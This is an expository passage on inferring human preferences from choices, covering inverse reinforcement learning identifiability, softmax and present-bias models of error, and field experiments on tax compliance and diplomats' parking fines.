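
Here f(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward next period counts compared with the same reward now. V(s) is the total value the person can expect from situation s onwards, and λ is how noisy her choices are:

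π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / λ)

With λ = 1, this is the same rule as for the diner. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when their noise levels match, the two fields' models produce the same choice probabilities from the same rewards and discount factor, so no record of situations and choices, however long, can distinguish the two models.

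So choices alone can't show whether an unusual one, like the diner's meat lunch on day 21, is a slip or has a hidden reason. The maximum-entropy model adds a third possibility, that people like some variety in their own behaviour for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust doubt that they do. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who acts for someone else. If a woman gives to a charity collector on four days out of five, an assistant that gave on all five would be correcting a slip if she missed the other day by mistake, but overriding a good reason if she had, perhaps, an unpaid bill.

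### One free number for each situation

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives a formula for the reward, with v standing for the value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if the observer knows everything on the right of the formula except v, then v can be any function of the situation. Whatever number v(s) is assigned to each situation, the formula gives a reward function f. A person with that reward function will follow exactly the policy π, and v will be her value function.

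The proof compares v with the person's true value function under f. In the situation where the true value exceeds v by the most, the excess is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the excess can't be positive. By the same argument, the true value can't fall short of v anywhere, so the two are equal.

With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n rewards free, one for each situation. For a diner with two dishes and three situations (an ordinary day, cheap meat, a sign), six rewards have to be found from three independent probabilities.

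This is far less freedom than when the planner was unknown. If the person's choice doesn't affect what happens later, the free numbers add the same amount to every option in a situation and cancel out when options are compared. How often she takes each dish then shows how much more she values one than the other, but only relative to her own noise. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices don't separately identify the scale of the rewards and the level of the noise. Someone who cares twice as much but chooses twice as noisily will behave the same way, so equal giving rates don't show that two people care equally.

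The problem is harder when a choice affects the future, because the observer then has to split Q into the value of the act now and the value of what it leads to.

### A good deed or a good name

Suppose the woman who passes the collector gives with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps her money, however often she has given before. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Her situation is the number of gifts she has made so far, which rises by one when she gives. The odds of giving are 4 to 1, so giving must be worth ln 4 = 1.386 more to her than keeping, counting the present and the future together.

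She may simply value giving. The whole 1.386 is then immediate, and v in the formula is the same in every situation.

Alternatively, giving may have no immediate appeal but earn her a good name, with each gift making that name worth 0.154 more to her in every later period. Today, that increase is worth 0.154 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.154 × 9, which is again 1.386. In the formula, v rises by 1.54 with each gift. Cao and colleagues state their theorem for a finite number of situations, whereas the number of gifts here has no limit. However, putting the rewards into the softmax rule confirms that both explanations predict giving 80% of the time.

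The same formula can describe any mixture of the two, and even a woman who dislikes giving. The table shows four explanations and what each predicts if something changes.

| Explanation | Immediate worth of giving | Worth of a good name, per gift and period | Gives now | Gives if γ falls to 0.5 | Gives if nobody can find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values giving | 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
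| Half and half | 0.693 | 0.077 | 80% | 68% | 67% |
| Wants a good name | 0 | 0.154 | 80% | 54% | 50% |
| Dislikes giving, wants a good name very much | −1.386 | 0.308 | 80% | 25% | 20% |

A good reputation is worth less today if the future is discounted more heavily. At γ = 0.5, a reputational benefit of 0.154 per period has a present value of 0.154 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.154, which implies a giving rate of about 54% under the softmax rule. The giving rate of the woman who values giving itself does not change.

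Some decisions don't depend on her motive. With γ still at 0.9, always giving from today is better than never giving by a discounted total of 13.86 under both explanations. If she values giving, the benefit is 1.386 each period; if she wants a good name, it builds up from zero as the gifts accumulate. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward function that fits her behaviour. An assistant deciding whether to donate for her in the same circumstances therefore wouldn't need to know why she gives. But the result holds only while the discount factor and the consequences of her actions stay the same. At γ = 0.5, the advantage of always giving is 2.77 if she values giving and only 0.31 if she wants a good name.

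### Settling the question by assumption

Economists often fix the free numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every situation. Each situation has one free number, so one known reward is exactly enough to determine it.

Some applications have a natural choice of action whose reward can be fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction chapter by chapter. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the series, so it is reasonable to set the reward for quitting and all later rewards to zero.

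An analyst who chooses the obvious anchor for the giver, a reward of zero whenever she keeps her money, rules out the reputation explanation. On that explanation, she enjoys her good name even on days when she keeps her money, so the reward for keeping isn't zero and rises with each past gift. With that reward fixed at zero, the formula forces v to be constant, and the analyst will conclude that she values giving itself. The model will still fit her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit all the data and still predict wrongly when circumstances change.

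### Watching the same values in a second setting

We can better separate present from future rewards by observing behaviour under the same reward function but with another discount factor or in another environment. In the table, each explanation predicts a different giving rate when γ falls to 0.5, so her actual rate would show how far she acts for her reputation.

Cao and colleagues state when this works in general. In any one setting, some changes to the reward function leave behaviour exactly as it was. For instance, the woman's giving stays at 80% if the gift is worth less to her and her good name is worth more by the right amount. Two settings are "value-distinguishing" if the only changes that leave behaviour the same in both are those that add one constant to every reward. The two policies then identify the reward function up to that constant, unless no single reward function fits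 them both. Choices can't reveal the constant because it changes the value of every option equally.

They also tried this on a computer-generated problem with ten situations and five actions. Given the complete policy for γ = 0.95, their program started from six random points and each time found a reward function that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but wasn't the true one. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program consistently came close to the true rewards, up to a constant.

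How much a real person cares about the future is hard to change, so changing the environment is usually more practical. The collector could hand out sealed envelopes so that nobody learns who gave. A gift would then no longer improve the woman's reputation, and the explanations would become even easier to tell apart, as the last column of the table shows.

### What more people can add

An observer may also be able to watch several people. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check, using a matrix built from the discount factors and the transition probabilities of the settings. With two people and n situations, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n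 − 1 independent equations. With three people, the rank must be 3n − 1. If the transition probabilities are known accurately enough, an analyst can therefore find out whether the planned comparison could work before collecting any choices.

When two people differ only in their discount factors, the condition depends on whether their actions lead to sufficiently different futures. The charity example meets it, because in every situation a gift leads to a better name and keeping the money doesn't. The condition fails if part of the situation is beyond everyone's control, such as the weather. If the woman is happier on sunny days whatever she does with her money, this never affects her choices, because she can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases no number of people is enough to identify the reward function, even up to a constant.

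An observer can still often predict behaviour in a new setting without knowing the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when watching another person in the new setting would not narrow down the rewards any further. In one simulation, agents moved around a grid while a random wind pushed them. The rewards were unidentifiable, but with observations of four agents under different wind patterns, a program could compute the best policy for a new pattern.

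It also helps to know what kinds of things people care about. In a model of a company's investment decisions, observing two firms wasn't enough to identify an arbitrary reward function. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), observing the same two firms was enough to identify it exactly.

All of these results require the people to share one reward function. Suppose a patient woman (γ = 0.9) gives 80% of the time because she values giving. An impatient man (γ = 0.5) values it only slightly, at 0.154, and gives 54% of the time. Neither cares about reputation. But these rates match the two in the table for someone who wants a good reputation, so an observer who assumes that the man and woman share a reward function will conclude that both give only for reputation. The observer can't detect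 the mistake from the data, because every pair of giving rates in this example fits some shared reward function. In some other cases no shared reward function fits, and the observer can tell that the assumption is wrong.

### When the discount factor is unknown too

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how much each person cares about the future, but researchers rarely know this. Many set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. Others look for something that changes what a person can expect later but not what she gets now, and use her response to measure how much the future matters to her. The assumption that it has no effect on her current reward is called an exclusion restriction.

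*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) discusses an example from American prescription drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future will cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead will cut back as she approaches it late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug benefits her equally and costs her the same at any two levels of spending below the threshold.

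Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction can leave more than one possible discount factor, although many economists had assumed it yields only one. The possible values are separate points, and there are finitely many of them once values very close to 1 are set aside. In their example, a person chooses between two options in three situations. She takes the first option 50% of the time in one situation and 49% of the time in another, and the immediate payoffs in those two situations are the same. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain this difference exactly. Her response depends on how much she cares about the future multiplied by how much is at stake there, and the amount at stake itself depends on the discount factor. Caring little about a large difference can therefore lead to the same choices as caring a lot about a small one.

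The two values of γ would lead to different judgements of the woman who gives to charity. At γ = 0.95, a good name worth 0.073 per period for each gift would be enough to explain her giving. At γ = 0.34, it would have to be worth 2.69, about 37 times as much. An observer might reasonably find that implausible and conclude that she values giving itself.

Some problems have a single answer, including many decisions about when to stop or start afresh, such as replacing an engine, where one action wipes out the effects of earlier choices. Using several exclusion restrictions can also help, since the true discount factor has to satisfy all of them. A model with an exclusion restriction can be inconsistent with the data, whereas the bare model can fit any choices. However, Abbring and Daljord's main results still depend on fixing the payoff of one reference option at zero, or at least to a known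 pattern.

### Beliefs, the decision rule and stable values

Each of these results assumes the softmax rule. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. also assume that the observer knows the discount factors and that the rewards stay the same across settings. If the woman gives out of habit, she may well continue at 80% when the envelopes are sealed, and an observer using the softmax rule would infer that she values the gift itself.

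The results also assume that the observer knows what people believe about the consequences of their actions. Usually this means assuming rational expectations, where people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the woman suspects that the collector marks the envelopes, she still expects a gift to improve her reputation, so she will continue to give 80% of the time. An observer who thinks she trusts the envelopes will get her motive wrong.

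An observer who already knows the rewards can reverse the method and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. With that assumption, and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, Anderson and colleagues used the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs were making the players serve less well than they could. An observer can't make the same kind of assumption about the woman and the collector, because what she wants is what the observer is trying to find out.

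There is some evidence that the assumptions can hold well enough in practice. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict accurately how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Such a test checks the assumed rule, beliefs and rewards together, for the change the experiment made. It is most useful for identifying motives when the rival explanations predict different responses to that change and the change leaves the rewards themselves unaltered. A sealed envelope might alter the rewards, because some people may find an anonymous gift more satisfying than a public one, and others may take the envelope as a hint that the collector doubts their sincerity.

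## Choosing a model of human error

The softmax rule allows only for random mistakes. People also repeat the same mistake, and an observer who treats all mistakes as random will interpret a repeated one as a preference. Even when mistakes are random, the observer has to separate how much someone cares from how randomly she chooses.

### Caring more or choosing more carefully

Suppose the diner takes the vegetarian dish on 88% of days. The precision, β (1/λ in the earlier notation), measures how reliably she picks the better option. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value between the dishes, and for 88% it is about 2. Her choices could therefore come from a strong preference and careless choosing (a difference of 2 units with a precision of 1) or from a weak preference and careful choosing (a difference of 0.5 units with a precision of 4).

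An observer can separate these cases by adding something of known value to one dish. If the canteen makes the meat dish 0.5 units better, the careless diner who cares a lot will still take the vegetarian dish 82% of the time, while the careful, nearly indifferent one will take it half the time. In practice, observers usually use money. If taking $1 off the price of meat lowers a diner's log odds of choosing the vegetarian dish from 2 to 1.5, her preference for it is worth $4 to her. Rushing the diners wouldn't separate the cases, because if it halved their precision, the vegetarian share would fall to 73% in both.

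This mistake is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who uses the wrong precision still ranks all policies as the person's true rewards would. An assistant that orders only for the diner will therefore order the right lunch. But if it weighs her wishes against someone else's and assumes that both people choose with equal precision, it will think that the more careful chooser cares more. It can also go wrong if her precision varies. If she rushes at lunch and plans dinner carefully, she will seem to care less about lunch than she does.

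### Present bias and short planning

Many errors are biased in one direction. People who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 sometimes take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes the $100. When both rewards are 30 days further away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

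People with this present bias differ in whether they expect it. A naive person plans as if she will keep her current priorities, while a sophisticated person knows she will be tempted and plans around it.

Other people don't look far ahead. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model someone who counts all rewards within the next h steps equally and ignores later ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use a short horizon to represent limited computation, because a person who can't work through every sequence of moves considers only the next few. She may look impatient, but she would want the distant reward if she thought of it.

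*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker, Alice, who takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same chain is closer to where she started. If she wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

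Some made-up numbers show how present bias explains her route. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6, with k = 1 and delays in minutes. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 minutes away, the one on her route 5, and the café 6. When she sets out, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and a doughnut from the nearer shop 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop on her route, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now a minute away, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in for a doughnut.

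Beth has the same values but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in, so she takes a 7-minute route that avoids the shop. At the start, taking this route is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her, slightly more than the nearest doughnut. Someone with a horizon of four minutes would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, because she wouldn't consider anything more than four minutes ahead.

### What an observer infers from noise alone

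Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave their program data on three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. The program covered many combinations of values, biases and noise levels, and calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. When present bias was left out of the model, the same method inferred that she preferred doughnuts. It had to treat the café trip as noise, which also made its predictions of her next choice uncertain. Allowing for this one common bias reversed the conclusion, although a probability of 59% is far from certain.

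They also showed the trips to 50 people, of whom 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts, though it suggests that many don't judge her preference just by counting meals. When Evans and colleagues showed other people only Alice's walk, with no background, more of them thought that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or that she liked the second one better, than thought she was tempted.

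The program also needs a normative assumption about which moment's preferences count, as with the party guest and the chips. It uses the undiscounted values, not the craving she felt at the door.

Alice's route happens to reveal the plan she abandoned, but most records of choices don't. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, explain that economists therefore look for people who go out of their way to restrict their own later choices, as Beth does with her detour. Naive people don't do this, so someone who doesn't may still be present-biased. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that a published test for sophisticated present bias is too lenient. It checks only the equations that hold at a consumer's best choice, so it passes some spending records that no sophisticated present-biased consumer could have produced. *Identifying Dynamic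 Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions that narrow the strength of the bias to one value, but assumes that the person is fully aware of the bias.

### Learning the errors from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to present bias might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

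They tried to avoid choosing a bias by training a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does. The demonstrators were simulated walkers in mazes: one optimal, two with present bias (naive and sophisticated), one with a short horizon, one overconfident and one underconfident, each with and without random noise. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to make some assumptions. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes. In one version, the network also learned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards before inferring the rewards in another 1,000. In another, they assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, so the network began by imitating an optimal planner and then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together.

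The table compares these versions with fixed assumptions. "Reward recovered" is the share of the available reward someone would get by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Reward recovered, average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator's moves predicted in new mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume optimal choice | 67% | 61% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learn planning from mazes with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
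| Learn planning, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planning with neither aid | 3% | 72% |

Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but it lost some accuracy because a neural network plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner had no model of the biases, yet it also did better than the learned planners on every biased demonstrator without noise. When there was noise, the exact planner sometimes recovered less than 10%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases.

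The last row of the table shows the risk of judging a model by its predictions. The network with neither aid predicted the demonstrator's moves best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, because it could explain the behaviour by any combination of planning and rewards that fitted.

### When mistakes reveal more

An observer who understands Alice's bias can learn more from her walk than from a perfectly rational person's. If a patient, rational person walks past doughnuts to the café, the observer learns only that the café is worth more than 6. Alice sets off for the café, so its value c must satisfy c/7 > 6/5, which means c > 8.4. She then stops for a doughnut, so 6 > c/2, which means c < 12.

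Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect in simulations. They measured how much behaviour reveals about rewards by the mutual information between rewards and policy, which is how much learning the policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the rewards. They compared rational behaviour with eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems, including present bias, short horizons, optimism and softmax noise. Seven of the eight, at some strength, allowed better inference about the rewards than rational behaviour did, as long as the observer had the right model of the irrationality.

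Their clearest example is a driver merging into traffic, who has one of four possible preferences about speed and other matters. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her preferences, so the observer gives her true preferences a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who plans three steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and the probability the observer gives her true preferences typically rises to 50%.

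The advantage disappears if the observer uses the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than the initial guess made before seeing any behaviour. A short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off, but an observer who assumes softmax noise will conclude that she values the small reward nearly as much as the larger one.

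The model doesn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming softmax noise, and so did confusing a short horizon with heavy discounting. Alice's case shows why. If the observer assumes k = 2 when the true value is 1, the estimated range for the café's value widens from 8.4–12 to 8.7–18. The upper limit is much too high, but the observer still infers that Alice values the café more than the doughnut. The experiments used simulated people whose biases the experimenters chose, and real people mix several biases at once.

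### How wrong a model can be

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes softmax noise can infer rewards with the same best actions as a person's true rewards, even if her mistakes follow a different pattern. This holds if, in every situation, she takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. Alice doesn't meet this condition if she usually gives in at the door, which is why the noise-only model gets her wrong.

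The result applies to the version of the softmax rule in which people value each action as if they will choose perfectly afterwards. If the observer also needs to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong precision. The same is true of the maximum-entropy version. If the observer assumes perfectly optimal choice, no error is harmless.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of what actions lead to, removes even the guarantee about best actions. Consider again the woman who gives to a charity collector 80% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.95 could explain her behaviour by a dislike of giving (−2) and a good name, worth 0.178 per period, that each gift earns her. At 0.95 the good name is worth 0.178 × 19 = 3.38 today, which outweighs the dislike by the required 1.39. At her true discount factor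 it is worth only 0.178 × 9 = 1.60, which is less than the dislike, so an assistant that used these rewards with the correct discount factor would never give on her behalf. An observer who could rule out that she dislikes giving wouldn't make this mistake.

That theorem requires exactly the same best actions, so it does not show whether a small error in the model does only a little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

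Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result with a deliberately contrived example. Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and an observer sees her choose 0.9. If she follows the softmax rule, she probably likes high settings. But suppose she departs from the rule in one case: if she likes very low settings, she picks from a tiny interval around 0.9 far more often than the rule predicts. The interval is so narrow that she still rarely picks from it, so the softmax rule describes her almost perfectly. Yet her choice of 0.9 is strong evidence that she likes low settings. They prove that, when actions vary continuously like this, such a person exists for any data set and any assumed model, however small the permitted difference between the model and her behaviour. The squared error in the inferred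 reward can be more than half the largest possible.

They reply to their own result that real people are unlikely to have quirks located exactly at the recorded actions. If the log-likelihood of every choice has a single, sufficiently sharp peak as the reward varies, then the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the person's choices and the model's)

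where c measures how sharp the peak is. Making the model twice as accurate then halves the limit on the error. They tested this on simulated biases and on ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous ones.

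The experiments are encouraging, but they were easy cases. In the spacecraft game, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely the case. They also object that two reward functions can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If a person has two options, rewards between −1 and 1 and a true discount factor of 0.9, an observer who assumes 0.95 is only guaranteed that the divergence is at most 40. By comparison, the divergence between someone who gives 80% of the time and a model that predicts 50% is only 0.19. The optimistic view is therefore most plausible when an observer already knows roughly what a person might care about and has only one or two quantities to estimate.

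### People who are still learning what they like

All the models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a canteen tries dishes to find out which she likes, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use two models of such a learner to study what an observer can infer about her preferences.

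A no-regret learner may choose in any way, provided that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well by assuming each time that her previous choice was the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than hers. If her situation varies, the observer can do the same separately for each situation, adding at most one unit of loss for each.

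The observer can't learn how strongly such a person prefers one option to another. A diner who takes the vegetarian dish every day is a no-regret learner whether she loves it or likes all the dishes equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of days.

A Boltzmann learner follows the softmax rule, using her current estimates of what each option is worth to her, which improve over time. Because she sometimes chooses worse options, an observer can estimate how much worse they are by taking each option's share of her choices over the whole period, including the early days, and applying the softmax rule in reverse. The average error shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. Suppose the diner picks evenly between two dishes for ten days and then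 takes the vegetarian one 88% of the time, with a precision of 1. After 100 days its overall share is about 84%, which implies a difference in value of 1.67. After 1,000 days the share implies a difference of 1.96, close to the true value of 2.

This method works only if the observer knows the precision, because the formula divides by it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues have conjectured but not proved a further guarantee on how closely the observer can match the learner's eventual choice probabilities. Neither model fits someone who never learns. If Alice stops for doughnuts every time she passes the shop, her average loss doesn't shrink, and an observer who assumes her latest choice was her best will keep recommending doughnuts.

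### Comparing several models

No one knows the right model of a person's errors in advance, so it makes sense to fit several. For Alice, these might be softmax noise alone, naive present bias, sophisticated present bias, and a short horizon, each with a range of strengths.

The observer should then compare the models' predictions in situations left out of the fitting. For example, the observer could ask Alice at breakfast which lunch she wants delivered at noon. Both meals are then equally far off, so present bias predicts that she will order from the café, while the noise-only model that explained her meals by a liking for doughnuts predicts that she will order doughnuts. This is a better test than leaving out a few ordinary days, because models that agree about her usual walk will agree about those days too.

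An observer can reject a model that predicts behaviour inaccurately, but the maze experiments show that accurate predictions aren't enough reason to trust one. The observer also needs an assumption, such as that people are usually close to optimal, or evidence from tasks in which people's goals are known.

Finally, the observer should report the values on which the surviving models agree. With the distances used above, naive present bias can explain Alice's walk only if k is greater than 0.25. For every such k, the café must be worth more than 7.5 when a doughnut is worth 6, so the observer can report that Alice, if she is naive, values the café over a quarter more than a doughnut. The upper limit on the café's value depends on k, and is 9 if k is 0.5 and 18 if k is 2. If a model in which she likes doughnuts best and didn't know about the nearer shop also survives, the observer can't yet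 say which she prefers, and should find out what she knew.

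## Testing whether a constraint explains the behaviour

Comparing models of error only makes sense if the person had the options the observer thinks she had. If the café was closed on the days Alice ate doughnuts, her meals are no evidence that she prefers doughnuts.

### A ban and a strong dislike

Suppose the diner can pay for lunch only with a company card that doesn't work at the meat counter. She will take the vegetarian dish whatever the meat costs. A colleague with a working card dislikes meat so much that someone would have to pay her $40 to eat it. If each dollar shifts her log odds by 0.5, as in the earlier example, an offer of $20 would get her to eat meat only about once in 22,000 lunches. An observer who never offers more than $20 will see the same choices from both women.

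An offer of $50 would separate them, because the colleague would almost always accept. But if she refused that too, she might have a dislike worth $100. When someone refuses every offer, the observer learns only that any dislike she has is worth more than the largest offer. In the softmax formula, a ban has the same effect as an infinitely strong dislike, so refusing a finite offer can't prove that there is a ban.

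Money can also remove the constraint. A diner who can't afford meat can buy it once someone pays her to, and a diner who expects a $40 fine for eating it will accept $50 just as her colleague does. Lifting the suspected constraint is therefore a better test than continuing to raise the offer.

### Lifting one limit

The observer should first list the options the diner really had by checking her card, her budget, and whether the meat sells out before she arrives. The observer should then lift one limit, ideally for some diners picked at random, and leave the other limits in place. If the card starts working and she switches to meat, the card was keeping her from it. If she doesn't switch, something else is enough to stop her.

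She must know that the card works, or she may keep choosing the vegetarian dish out of ignorance. The same people should be able to see what she eats before and after the change, so that social pressure stays constant.

This reading of her response assumes that the working card affects her lunch only by making meat available (an exclusion restriction). The assumption fails if she takes the old block to mean that her employer thought eating meat was wrong, and the change to mean that it no longer does. Rules can also weaken the motive they are meant to support. In a field experiment in Germany, Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that telling people about a legal norm reduced intrinsic motivation among those who had little to begin with and had no effect on those who had a lot. An observer can check for such effects by announcing the rule to one group without enforcing it.

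### A church tax that nobody enforced

Protestants in one metropolitan area of Bavaria owe their church district a local tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. The district asks them by letter to work out what they owe and transfer it. It has the right to check their income tax returns, but until 2012 it had never done so. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) linked the payments of 35,603 members to their tax records, which showed what each person owed. Payments are private, so pressure from neighbours is an unlikely motive.

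Among members who received the usual letter, 20.9% paid at least what they owed, and nine in ten of the rest paid nothing. The payers may have wrongly expected an audit, so Dwenger and colleagues told a randomly chosen group that there would be none. In that group, people who had paid in full the year before didn't change their behaviour significantly, so fear of an audit doesn't explain why they paid.

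Other groups read that the chance of an audit was 10%, 20% or 50%. The ratio of evaders to people who paid the exact sum was 24% lower in these groups than in the group told that there would be no audits. Previous evaders accounted for the change. The three probabilities had similar effects, so some people may have responded to the news that the church took the tax seriously rather than to the risk. Another letter threatened a 50% chance of an audit for anyone who paid €10 or less, and none for anyone who paid more. Payments of up to €10 became rarer and payments just above €10 became more common. This suggests that some people did respond to the risk, because a reminder of duty would give them no reason to pay slightly more than €10.

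Evasion had other causes besides a lack of enforcement. A shorter letter with no threat lowered the ratio of evaders to exact payers by 29% compared with the old letter. The old letter had probably confused some members. However, according to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, the short letter also emphasised the legal obligation, so it could have worked by making people feel obliged.

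The best evidence of duty is that 55.5% of those who paid at least what they owed paid exactly that amount, although overpaying was welcome and underpaying had no penalty. Dwenger and colleagues found a spike at that amount with few payments on either side, which they interpret as evidence of a sense of duty to obey the law. People who wanted to support the parish would have no reason to stop there, and guilt about underpaying should leave a gap in payments just below the amount owed and extra payments just above it.

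That seems plausible, but the tax has only six possible amounts, and a member who wants to give something may pick the one in the letter for convenience. Habit could also contribute, since people who paid in full in 2011 had done so in about two of the previous three years. The published version, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (2016), concludes only that duty may explain a significant fraction of voluntary payment. The experiment also doesn't show that the evaders have no sense of duty, since some may think this particular tax is unjustified.

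### Diplomats who didn't have to pay parking fines

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines until late 2002. In the preceding five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The city then gained the power to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) compared the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries before and after this change.

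Before New York City began enforcing parking fines against diplomats, Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while Norway's, Sweden's and Japan's had none. Diplomats from countries ranked as more corrupt had more unpaid tickets, even after adjusting for national income. The difference in corruption between Nigeria and Norway was associated with a difference of about 80% in unpaid tickets.

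After the change, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. The fall was still over 90% when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well, so most offenders stopped parking illegally rather than just starting to pay. Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 a year. In the later data alone, there is almost no difference between Kuwait's diplomats and Norway's.

The Norwegians' earlier record shows that they didn't need the threat of losing their plates to park legally, but not whether they acted from duty. They may have feared trouble with their own foreign ministry or wanted to be good guests. Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, gives some support to the second possibility, since it found more violations among diplomats from countries with less favourable views of the United States. Having no unpaid tickets also doesn't always mean that diplomats parked legally.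 Turkey's diplomats had none, but they often parked illegally and paid the fines.

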